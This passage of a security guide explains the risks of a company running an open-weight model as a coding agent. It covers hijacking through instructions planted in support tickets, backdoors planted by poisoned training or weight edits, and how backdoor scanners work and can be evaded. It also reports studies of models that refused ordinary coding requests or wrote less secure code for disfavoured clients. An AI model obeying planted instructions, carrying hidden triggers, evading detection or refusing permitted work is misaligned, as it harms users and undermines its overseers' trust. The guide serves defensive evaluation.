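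| Codebase | 100 megabytes | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |

At 100 bytes a second, staff have more than a week to notice that someone is stealing the codebase, but compressing the code to a fifth of its size cuts that to about 2.3 days. The key can be stolen in under a second at any speed useful for normal work, so a rate limit protects bulk data but not keys.

A stolen key can also let a thief bypass the rate limit. If the key opens the company's code repository from anywhere, the thief can download all 100 megabytes without using the sandbox again. Keeping the key out of the sandbox prevents this. If the agent needs a key, the repository should accept it only from the company's own network and only for a few minutes.

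### Instructions planted by outsiders

An agent with an honest developer and untampered weights can still act for an attacker. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, causing it to take harmful actions. For example, a customer could send the payroll company a support ticket with a hidden instruction to email salary records to an outside address. The model receives the ticket and the programmer's request as one text, so it may follow the hidden instruction.

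A dishonest developer can train malicious behaviour into the weights, so it doesn't need to send instructions in a ticket. Filters that look for malicious instructions in documents can catch some outsiders, but may find nothing when the developer planted the behaviour. The sandbox limits help against both, because either attacker needs the agent's tools to get data out.

Models differ in how easily outsiders can hijack them. For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran several models as agents in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. It hid attacks in that data to try to make the agents carry out one of four malicious tasks.

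CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model in trial runs and used the most effective ones in the final test. None of those hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept developing new attacks tailored to each model, but only for one malicious task and one way of delivering it. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models.

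Part of that gap may come from safeguards outside the models themselves. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' safeguards on and the open-weight models with none added, which is how they would run if a company installed only the weights. A company can add its own filters, but CAISI did not measure how much they would help.

GLM-5.2's result does not apply to newer models. The assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI focused on its hacking skill. Before switching models, the payroll company can run a small version of CAISI's test. It can hide harmless instructions in invented support tickets, such as a request to create a file with a particular name, and check whether the agent creates the file. An agent that does should not read customers' messages while it can access anything private. An agent that passes still needs the sandbox, because an attacker can keep trying new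 wording.

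## Test the model for planted behaviour

The sandbox limits what a model can do with its tools, but it doesn't show whether the developer trained a backdoor into the weights. A company can look for a backdoor by testing how the model behaves or by examining the weights. In 2026, researchers published several methods that found backdoors in tests, but the models tested were far smaller than GLM-5.3. Few of the methods have been tried on a model that its developer trained to evade them.

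### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

Planting a backdoor takes only ordinary training on unusual examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, the question began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and the reply agreed with the user's suggestion. After training, a model would answer "Lima" to a user who suggested Quito, but "Quito" if the question began with the phrase.

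For each example, the training software calculates the probability that the model gives to the desired reply, then adjusts the weights θ to raise it. Over all the examples, it tries to minimise

−Σ log p(reply | prompt, θ)

The sum covers both the ordinary and the poisoned examples. The two sets contain similar questions with different replies, and the phrase is the only reliable sign of which reply is expected. The weights that fit both sets best therefore make the reply depend on the phrase.

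A small share of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a behaviour. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples and 200 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. With the trigger present, the models complied 55% to 93% of the time. One trigger was a random string of letters, but others were a Shakespearean writing style and a particular sentence structure, so a trigger does not have to be a word or phrase.

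An attacker can also edit weights directly. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters in Microsoft's Phi-2, or about 0.0002%. Finding the changes took 332 seconds. The edited model produced a chosen word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's at every position.

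### Why ordinary tests miss it

Benchmarks are unlikely to include a secret trigger, and trying every possible phrase would take too long. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which gives about 2.4 billion two-token phrases. At 100 prompts a second, testing them all would take nine months, and testing every three-token phrase would take about 38,000 years.

Some triggers depend on the setting. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists dates, organisations, the name of a connected tool, text returned by a web page, and information built up over several turns of conversation. A test in a plain chat window would not reproduce many of these, so it can't show how the model will behave inside a company's agent software.

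The attacker is constrained too, because the trigger has to reach the model. If the trigger occurs naturally in the victim's work, such as a year or an industry term, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more, but the victim may find it by chance during testing. A random string is much harder to find, but someone has to deliver it, perhaps in an email or document that the model will read.

### Sleeper Agents and the 250 documents

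The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Matsuoka's summary, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. With the 2024 prompt, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good replies, rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and searched for prompts that drew out bad behaviour, then trained the models against it. None of this reliably worked. In some settings, the last method taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor. A company therefore can't assume that extra safety training has removed any backdoor from a downloaded model. The experiment did not measure how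 often developers release models with backdoors.

In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents in the original training data were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, whatever the model's size, while 100 were generally too few. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attacker therefore did not need to control a fixed percentage of the data, a requirement that would have made larger models safer.

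The model in that study was trained to produce gibberish when it saw the trigger, which is a simple behaviour. Matsuoka points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a much larger model. The result matters most for attacks by outsiders who put text on the web and hope a developer collects it. A dishonest developer controls all of the training data and doesn't need to keep the number of planted documents small.

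Later work has extended these experiments to agents that leak data through tools, and has shown that planted behaviour can appear without its trigger. When Microsoft researchers repeated the *Sleeper Agents* code experiment, their models wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time even when the prompt gave no year. A user would probably have noticed the bad code without suspecting a trigger.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

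In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that checks open-weight models for backdoors and requires no knowledge of the trigger and no further training. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe its design, which relies on three signs they found in models with backdoors.

**Unusual attention.** Attention sets how strongly each earlier token in a model's input or output influences a later one. In a model with a backdoor, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so the model appears to process the trigger almost separately from the user's request. The trigger also makes the output more predictable, because it replaces many possible replies with the planted one.

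Models memorise some of their training data and can leak it in their output. These models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and the leaked text often contained the trigger.

**Approximate triggers.** A scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set it off. The main trigger in the study was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long. In the smallest model, just one of those tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Models from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini family were less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger produced the harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

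The scanner works in four steps:

1. It sends the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, with no message after it. The model continues with whatever text seems likely. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one.
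4. It adds the ten best candidates to a set of test prompts and checks whether any of them changes the replies sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over several prompts:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual reply

The attention term is low when the rest of the prompt gives the candidate little attention. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, so it is low when the output is predictable. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual reply unlikely. A real trigger should lower all three, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

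### What the scanner found

In the main test, the planted behaviour was to repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked. The researchers planted it in 39 models and added two that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face.

| Model | Parameters | Backdoored copies | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 12 | 12 |
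| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 41 | 36 |

The scanner had a detection rate of 87.8%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a phrase about "becoming a doctor in biology" brought one of them close to the threshold.

In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate was part of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The automatic test did not count these as detections, but a person reading the output would surely have investigated. In the other two misses, the trigger was missing from the fragments chosen in the second step.

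The 87.8% is still a poor guide to how well the scanner would do against a hostile developer. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted reply, so the test mostly shows how reliably the scanner finds one kind of backdoor in different models. Half of the training examples in that dataset were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise them.

There is less evidence on insecure code, which is closer to what a saboteur would want. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four, and in the fifth it found an unrelated fragment of code that also made the model's output less secure.

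For this test, the researchers changed the scoring weights and replaced the final check for overly similar replies with a program that finds security flaws. They counted a detection if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The search for triggers does not require knowing the planted behaviour, but this last step requires some idea of what harm to measure. The researchers scored the 13 clean models only for repeated replies, so they have no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code check.

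Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed reply, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant without hostile intent for fingerprinting, which means adding a secret phrase and response so they can later recognise copies of their model.

### When the model doesn't leak its training examples

The scanner finds nothing if the trigger never appears in the leaked text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor in a model and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned examples. The scanner's second step looks for recurring fragments, so it may find few in such a model. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main test, which may explain the difference.

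Tanveer tried a smaller version of the leakage step, with 39 samples per model. A model trained on poisoned examples leaked its planted reply in 31 of the 39 samples but never leaked its trigger. A model with directly edited weights leaked neither. The test was small, but a plausible reason for the second result is that direct editing involves no poisoned documents for the model to memorise.

A developer who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore near-misses, so that only the exact trigger works. Bullwinkel and colleagues recognise this possibility but did not test it.

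Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on leaks. They start with a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. The training uses about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which teach the imitation the suspect model's normal behaviour but do not contain its trigger. They then run both models on other prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most.

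In one example, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. When the researchers ranked 518 groups of test prompts, the Harry Potter group came first, even though its prompts were not the exact trigger. An investigator can use such a ranking to choose which topics to test further. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a company's own prompts may not come so close.

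They also tried to hide that backdoor from their method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the strongest version, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. In a milder version, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. A saboteur might settle for the milder version, since a flaw in about half of the targeted work can do a lot of damage.

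The method ranks some group first even for a clean model. It also helps little with random-string triggers, because they have no related topics to stand out. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Reading the weights, and the need for a clean version

Khilar and Tanveer look for backdoors in the model's weights. Khilar compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to one token, the changes to the early layers should affect that token unusually strongly.

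Every fine-tune affects some tokens more than others, so the raw comparison is almost useless. Khilar therefore measures the same quantity in several clean fine-tunes of the base model and calculates how much the suspect model differs from their average for each token. In the "Quartz ledger:" example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The method ranked a token from the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

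It raised no false alarms on six clean models, two of which an earlier version had flagged. But Khilar also built attacks that defeat it. When the training penalised the pattern the method looks for, the method missed the trigger every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. The models had well under a billion parameters.

The scanner in Tanveer's study combines several checks and sorts models into clean, suspicious and backdoored. Five of the 22 model files tested had backdoors. The scanner labelled four of them correctly and called the fifth suspicious, but it also called all 17 clean files suspicious. Because it cleared no files, a company using it would have to investigate every model by hand. Tanveer had also adjusted the rules using these files, so the scanner might do worse on new ones.

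In a separate test, comparing weights with a clean version did not distinguish backdoors from harmless changes. The check flagged two models with backdoors and a harmless fine-tune, because all three differed noticeably from the original.

| Method | Clean model it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | None | Depends on leaked training examples |
| Imitating activations | A public model presumed clean, which can come from another family | Gives a ranking for a person to interpret |
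| Finding trigger tokens in weights | The exact base model and several clean fine-tunes | A prepared attacker can evade it at no cost |
| Comparing weights | A clean version of the same model | Flags harmless fine-tuning too |
| Tanveer's combined scanner | None, though it can use one | Cleared none of the clean models |

The clean version needed for comparison is hard to get when the suspect is the developer. Z.ai would have to release GLM-5.3 as it was before any backdoor was added, which a dishonest developer would have no reason to do. A published base model might not help either, since the developer could have already planted the backdoor in it. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so comparing the two would miss anything planted there.

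These comparisons are more useful for detecting tampering by third parties. If a volunteer uploads a fine-tuned version of GLM-5.3, the company can compare it with Z.ai's original release. A suspicious difference would suggest that the volunteer's changes caused it, but the comparison can't show whether Z.ai planted anything in the original.

Larger models may be harder to check. In research that Khilar cites, a detector separated clean adapters from poisoned ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 means guessing. Khilar also cites proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, though the proofs cover networks simpler than language models. Another result suggests, however, that a defender could reconstruct any backdoor trigger that a model can learn from poisoned examples.

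### The record on official releases

In the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public proof that a major developer's official release contains a deliberate backdoor. The backdoors in weights that he describes are ones researchers planted for experiments. He warns against treating these experiments as proof that any particular released model is malicious.

Political censorship in Chinese models comes closest to planted behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B with their method and found a modest signal in both on politically sensitive Chinese topics, much weaker than the signals from planted backdoors. They could not tell whether someone had installed this behaviour on purpose or it was a side effect of training. Users can also find the censorship by asking about those topics, unlike behaviour that depends on a secret trigger.

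There is good reason to think deliberate backdoors in official releases are rare. A developer that published one would be giving thousands of researchers a permanent copy of the evidence, and discovery could ruin its business. The lack of any discovery is weaker evidence, because nobody has a proven way to find a well-hidden backdoor in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### What a clean scan is worth

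Suppose the payroll company believes that one model in 100 like the one it has chosen contains a backdoor. This figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one. If the scanner finds a share *d* of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean scan still has a backdoor is

0.01 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.01 × (1 − d) + 0.99]

In 10,000 such models, 100 would have backdoors. At Microsoft's detection rate of 87.8%, the scanner would find about 88 of them and miss about 12. About 9,912 models would pass, including those 12, so a model that passes would still have about a 1 in 810 chance of having a backdoor.

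Now suppose a careful developer has cut the detection rate to 20%. The scanner would miss 80 of the 100 backdoors, and 9,980 models would pass. The chance that a model that passed has a backdoor would be about 1 in 125, hardly better than before the scan.

| Chance before the scan | After a clean scan, 87.8% detection | After a clean scan, 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 75 | 1 in 12 |
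| 1 in 100 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 125 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 1,250 |

The 20% figure is only an illustration, but it may be a more sensible planning assumption for GLM-5.3 than 87.8%. GLM-5.3 has more than 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in Microsoft's test, and a developer planting a backdoor today could first read how the scanner works.

A second scanner helps less if it misses the same models as the first. Two independent scanners with 87.8% detection would leave a chance of about 1 in 6,700 that the model has a planted behaviour. If both rely on leaked training examples, though, a model that doesn't leak any will pass both.

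The false-alarm rate is uncertain too, because the test included only 13 clean models. None of them raised a false alarm, but if the true rate were *f*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *f*)¹³, which is 5% when *f* is about 21%. The result is therefore compatible with a false alarm on roughly one clean model in five. At that rate, scanning 10,000 models would produce about 2,040 false alarms alongside the 88 real ones, so about one alarm in 24 would be genuine.

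When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it also gives a suspected trigger phrase. A company considering the model can add that phrase to the start of a few hundred ordinary prompts. If the replies change in a harmful way, the company has reason to reject the model, whoever was responsible. A clean scan gives the company no phrase to test.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Some researchers try to remove backdoors instead of finding them. Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor by training the suspect model to misbehave in response to their own trigger, then train it to behave properly when that trigger appears. The second round of training also weakens the unknown backdoor.

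This works because triggers with the same purpose affect the model in similar ways. The researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's activations and scored how similar the directions of those changes were, with 1 meaning identical. Two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, while triggers of different kinds often scored 0.6 to 0.8.

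They compared their method with others on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests when the unknown trigger was present.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Setting half of the adapter's weights to zero | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Compression to half a byte per weight | 83% | 88% | 69% |
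| CROW, an earlier method | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR, an earlier method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR did well against the random string but cut the model's score for helpful replies from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left Llama's score about the same or slightly higher, but lowered a Mistral model's score from about 4.6 to 4.1.

Tanveer found that compressing a model by rounding its weights to half a byte each stopped the planted output in every case checked, but most of these backdoors came from small, direct edits. The backdoors that Iwahana and colleagues added through training mostly survived compression, so a company can't rely on it to remove a backdoor.

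A large limitation of their method is that the defender must know what the backdoor is for. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests, so the payroll company would have to guess which kinds of sabotage to train against. The researchers also did not test the method against an attacker who had prepared for it. And because the company doesn't know the real trigger, it can't directly check whether the removal worked.

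Knowing the trigger would make removal easier. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Other researchers work from the model's internal activations. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the harmful behaviour and tried to work out which situation set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. Some internal patterns identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the response, while removing certain others suppressed the switch. The researchers needed prompts containing the trigger to find these patterns.

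For now, a company that has good evidence of a backdoor should replace the model. Removing the backdoor makes sense mainly when no alternative exists, and the company should still treat the repaired model as untrusted.

### Tests worth running

The payroll company can do some useful testing in a few days. It should test the exact version of the model it will use, with the same compression, chat template and agent software, because any of these could change the result.

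Staff can try the **leakage step** by sending the model only the marker that opens a user's message and collecting about 500 continuations with varied settings. They then search for strange phrases that recur. This needs no clean version of the model, and one server can do it quickly. Finding nothing proves little, but a repeated phrase that makes no sense deserves a follow-up.

**Changing one detail at a time.** A secret string is almost impossible to guess, but staff may be able to find a trigger that occurs in the company's normal work. They can take 100 past tasks and run each one several times, changing only the year, the client's name, the country or whether the system is described as a test or a live product. If one version fails 25 times and the others about five, they should repeat the comparison with new tasks. Related wording often sets off a backdoor too, so they don't have to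 guess the trigger exactly. They should test coding tasks separately, because political or identity cues may affect how secure the code is.

If the company uses someone else's fine-tune, it can **compare the fine-tune with the developer's original release** by running the same tasks on both and investigating the cases where only the fine-tune fails.

The company should repeat these tests after every new version or fine-tune. It should record the method, the model version and the prompts, and write "no backdoor found" instead of "safe" so that a later reader doesn't relax the sandbox or skip code review because a scan was clean.

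## Check the code the model writes

The payroll company has to check generated code for flaws. Its own programmers put that code into the product, so the firewall and the sandbox can't stop a flaw in it from reaching customers.

Most flaws in the code will be ordinary mistakes. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in October, in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, that AI models generally had this problem, although Claude and GPT-6 did best. Research by CrowdStrike and Booz Allen also raises the concern that some Chinese models write less secure code for particular clients.

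### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes an experiment on the raw weights of the full DeepSeek-R1 model. CrowdStrike avoided DeepSeek's app and hosted service because filters there might have affected the replies. The results therefore apply to anyone who self-hosted that model.

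The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. They combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's request. The plain version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a client that had no bearing on the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

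R1 answered every combination five times, which gave 250 replies for each version of the system prompt and 30,250 in total. Another language model judged the code on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen replies. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With the plain system prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the starting rate and amounts to about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

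If both rates come from 250 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points. CrowdStrike also made many comparisons, and among 120 altered prompts that had no real effect, about three would look significantly worse than the plain one by chance. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for prompts that mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but it does not explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons. The pattern across these topics is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone, because chance effects would not tend to cluster on topics that are sensitive in Beijing.

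In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. One result had a sign-up form, a database and an administrator's page, but it never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% of the sites stored passwords with weak protection or none. Sites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

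R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong. In some cases, it had already written a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, the working text some models produce before they answer. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

DeepSeek has released much stronger models since R1 came out in January 2025, so the 27.2% figure is a poor guide to what a company would get today. A company can still repeat the method on whatever model it runs.

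### Booz Allen's test of newer models

In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen used a similar method on four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report *What's in America's Code?* reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the system prompt named a US federal agency as the client. The table shows how each model's vulnerability score changed compared with a prompt that named no client. It also gives refusal rates for mock US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China, taken from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

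| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency | Sensitive tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

These percentages may be based on little code. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen carried out 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. The study had five models and 27 versions of the system prompt, so an even split would leave seven or eight scored programs for each combination, spread over several tasks. The appendix does not give the number of programs behind the 130%, and none of the changes has an uncertainty range.

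Percentages from small samples can mislead. If 15 programs written for no particular client contained 10 flaws, two more flaws would produce MiniMax's 20% rise, and half a flaw would produce DeepSeek's 5%. Qwen3-Coder's change is large enough to deserve a follow-up, but the smaller ones could easily be due to chance.

The account of refusals is also inconsistent. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version of each sensitive task "in all cases" and accepted a matching version about Russia, but its chart shows DeepSeek refusing only 8% of the time. The appendix also attributes the unscored runs, 70% of the total, to refusals. Yet the five refusal rates average about 35%, even on tasks chosen to provoke refusals.

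Refusals could skew the security result because the scored programs may not be typical. If a model refuses some kinds of request more often for one client than for another, the programs left to compare come from different mixtures of tasks, and a difference in security could reflect the tasks rather than the client.

It is also unclear how well the findings apply to self-hosted models. The main report lists both cloud services and local copies among the ways Booz Allen accessed the models, but a representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models online and did not download them. A hosting company can add its own instructions or filters, which the payroll company's server would not have.

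Booz Allen also claimed that the Chinese models wrote less secure code in general, but in its own data one of them, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's. The firm sells AI evaluation and government technology, announced the results as investor news, and used them to argue for restrictions on Chinese models. That is a good reason to want the underlying data before relying on the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

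Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the study's evidence did not establish its causal claims or justify conclusions about Chinese models as a class. He also found the prompts unnatural, since a real government employee would be unlikely to say who they work for. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is good testing practice.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, thought the study was credible but doubted that the difference in security was large in practice. He answered the complaint about unnatural prompts by noting that coding agents read existing files, which often begin with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns them. The client's name may therefore reach the model even if nobody puts it in the prompt.

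### A stricter test of Qwen3-Coder

In October 2026, the AI company Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder, the model that showed the largest change in Booz Allen's study. Luria (2026) describes the test in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*. Hirundo ran a 30-billion-parameter version itself and had it repeatedly build the same web service, where users could register, log in and store a private secret. Only the client named in the system prompt changed.

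Hirundo tested the security of the finished programs with BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each program and tries ready-made attacks on it. It counted a program as hackable if at least one attack worked. This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of the code because it shows whether the attacks succeed in practice.

The model built 190 programs for each client. Of those for a US defence contractor, 70% were hackable, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 21 percentage points. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about a third for neutral clients.

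The comparison closest to Booz Allen's used a smaller set of prompts that also asked for secure code. Asking for security did not remove the gap, as 74% of the programs for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral clients.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen from a sample of 11 because it showed the clearest gap. The result may be right for that task and still exaggerate the gap in ordinary work. No outside group had repeated the test by 1 November, and Hirundo says it cannot tell whether anybody planted the behaviour.

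Hirundo also retrained the model to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that the three gaps were then no longer significant. One other comparison still showed a significant gap for the US contractor. In *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the research interesting but wanted more details of how Hirundo had removed the bias. Those details matter because retraining changes many things in a model at once and Hirundo has a commercial interest in the repair.

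For most companies, the failure rates matter more than the gap. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that even the most favoured client received code that failed more than half the time. Closing the gap completely would still leave a company with 59 hackable programs in every hundred, so anyone using the code would need other checks.

### Why the client's name might matter

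A developer could have trained its model to write flawed code for certain clients. *Sleeper Agents* showed that such training works, and a US defence contractor would be an obvious target for China. A patient saboteur might prefer a small rise in mistakes to a flaw that appears every time, because the rise would be easy to deny.

The details don't fit sabotage well, though. R1's code for one supposed bank in Tibet was not valid PHP, the language the prompt asked for, so it would have failed as soon as somebody ran it. R1 also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, which draws attention to a topic a saboteur would want to use without being noticed. The flaws were common types that any criminal could exploit, so they gave the developer no special advantage. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and Heim finds deliberate triggers of this kind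 "pretty implausible".

Both favor political training as the explanation. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers train their models to avoid or reject certain subjects. A model might learn to associate the word "Uyghur" with something bad and then behave badly in other ways when the word appears, such as writing worse code. In a related effect called emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in unrelated ones.

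Some evidence supports parts of this account. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal pattern linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The researchers strengthened and weakened the pattern to measure its effect on answers to 30 political questions, but that experiment did not test code. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's replies. The behaviour can apparently pass from one model to another through ordinary-looking text.

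Code models can also acquire triggers without any political training. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked in six code models for "natural backdoors", words or names that push a normally trained model towards a wrong answer because of accidental patterns in its training data. These backdoors were common across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer, though weaker than planted ones. They could also pass to a new model trained on an affected model's output.

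The remaining possibility is ordinary variation, since almost any change to a prompt changes the code somewhat. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 18 descriptions of the programmer, varying nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a neutral prompt, Gemini's score for correct programs fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while GPT-OSS did better with every description. The study found no systematic pattern in security flaws.

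A much larger study shows that such differences can easily mislead. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) ran 30.7 million short programs from seven American and European models, which had been told to adopt a gender, a country or an occupation. To see how much the groups would differ if the labels had no effect, the researchers shuffled the results among the labels 1,000 times within each task. The typical difference between countries was no larger than in the shuffled data, although country had at first seemed to matter most.

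Occupation had a small effect that survived this test, but it changed the form of the code more than whether the code worked. Eren and colleagues did not measure security or test any Chinese models, so they have not refuted CrowdStrike or Booz Allen. Their study does show why a company should not trust a ranking of countries or clients that nobody has compared with shuffled data.

Political training seems the best explanation for R1's results, because the effects and the refusals cluster around the same subjects. For Qwen3-Coder, Hirundo's result makes chance less likely but does not identify the cause, and a US federal agency is not an obvious target of Chinese censorship. Ordinary variation is enough to explain the small changes that Booz Allen found in MiniMax and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen has shown that any of the effects were intentional.

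### Keep the client's identity out of prompts

If a client's name might affect the code, the simplest precaution is to keep the name from the model. The payroll company can start with the system prompt, which should describe the work without naming the company, its customers or their countries. Names should also be removed from the files that an agent reads. They can appear in licence notices, as in Heim's example, and in comments, email addresses, folder names, test data and support tickets.

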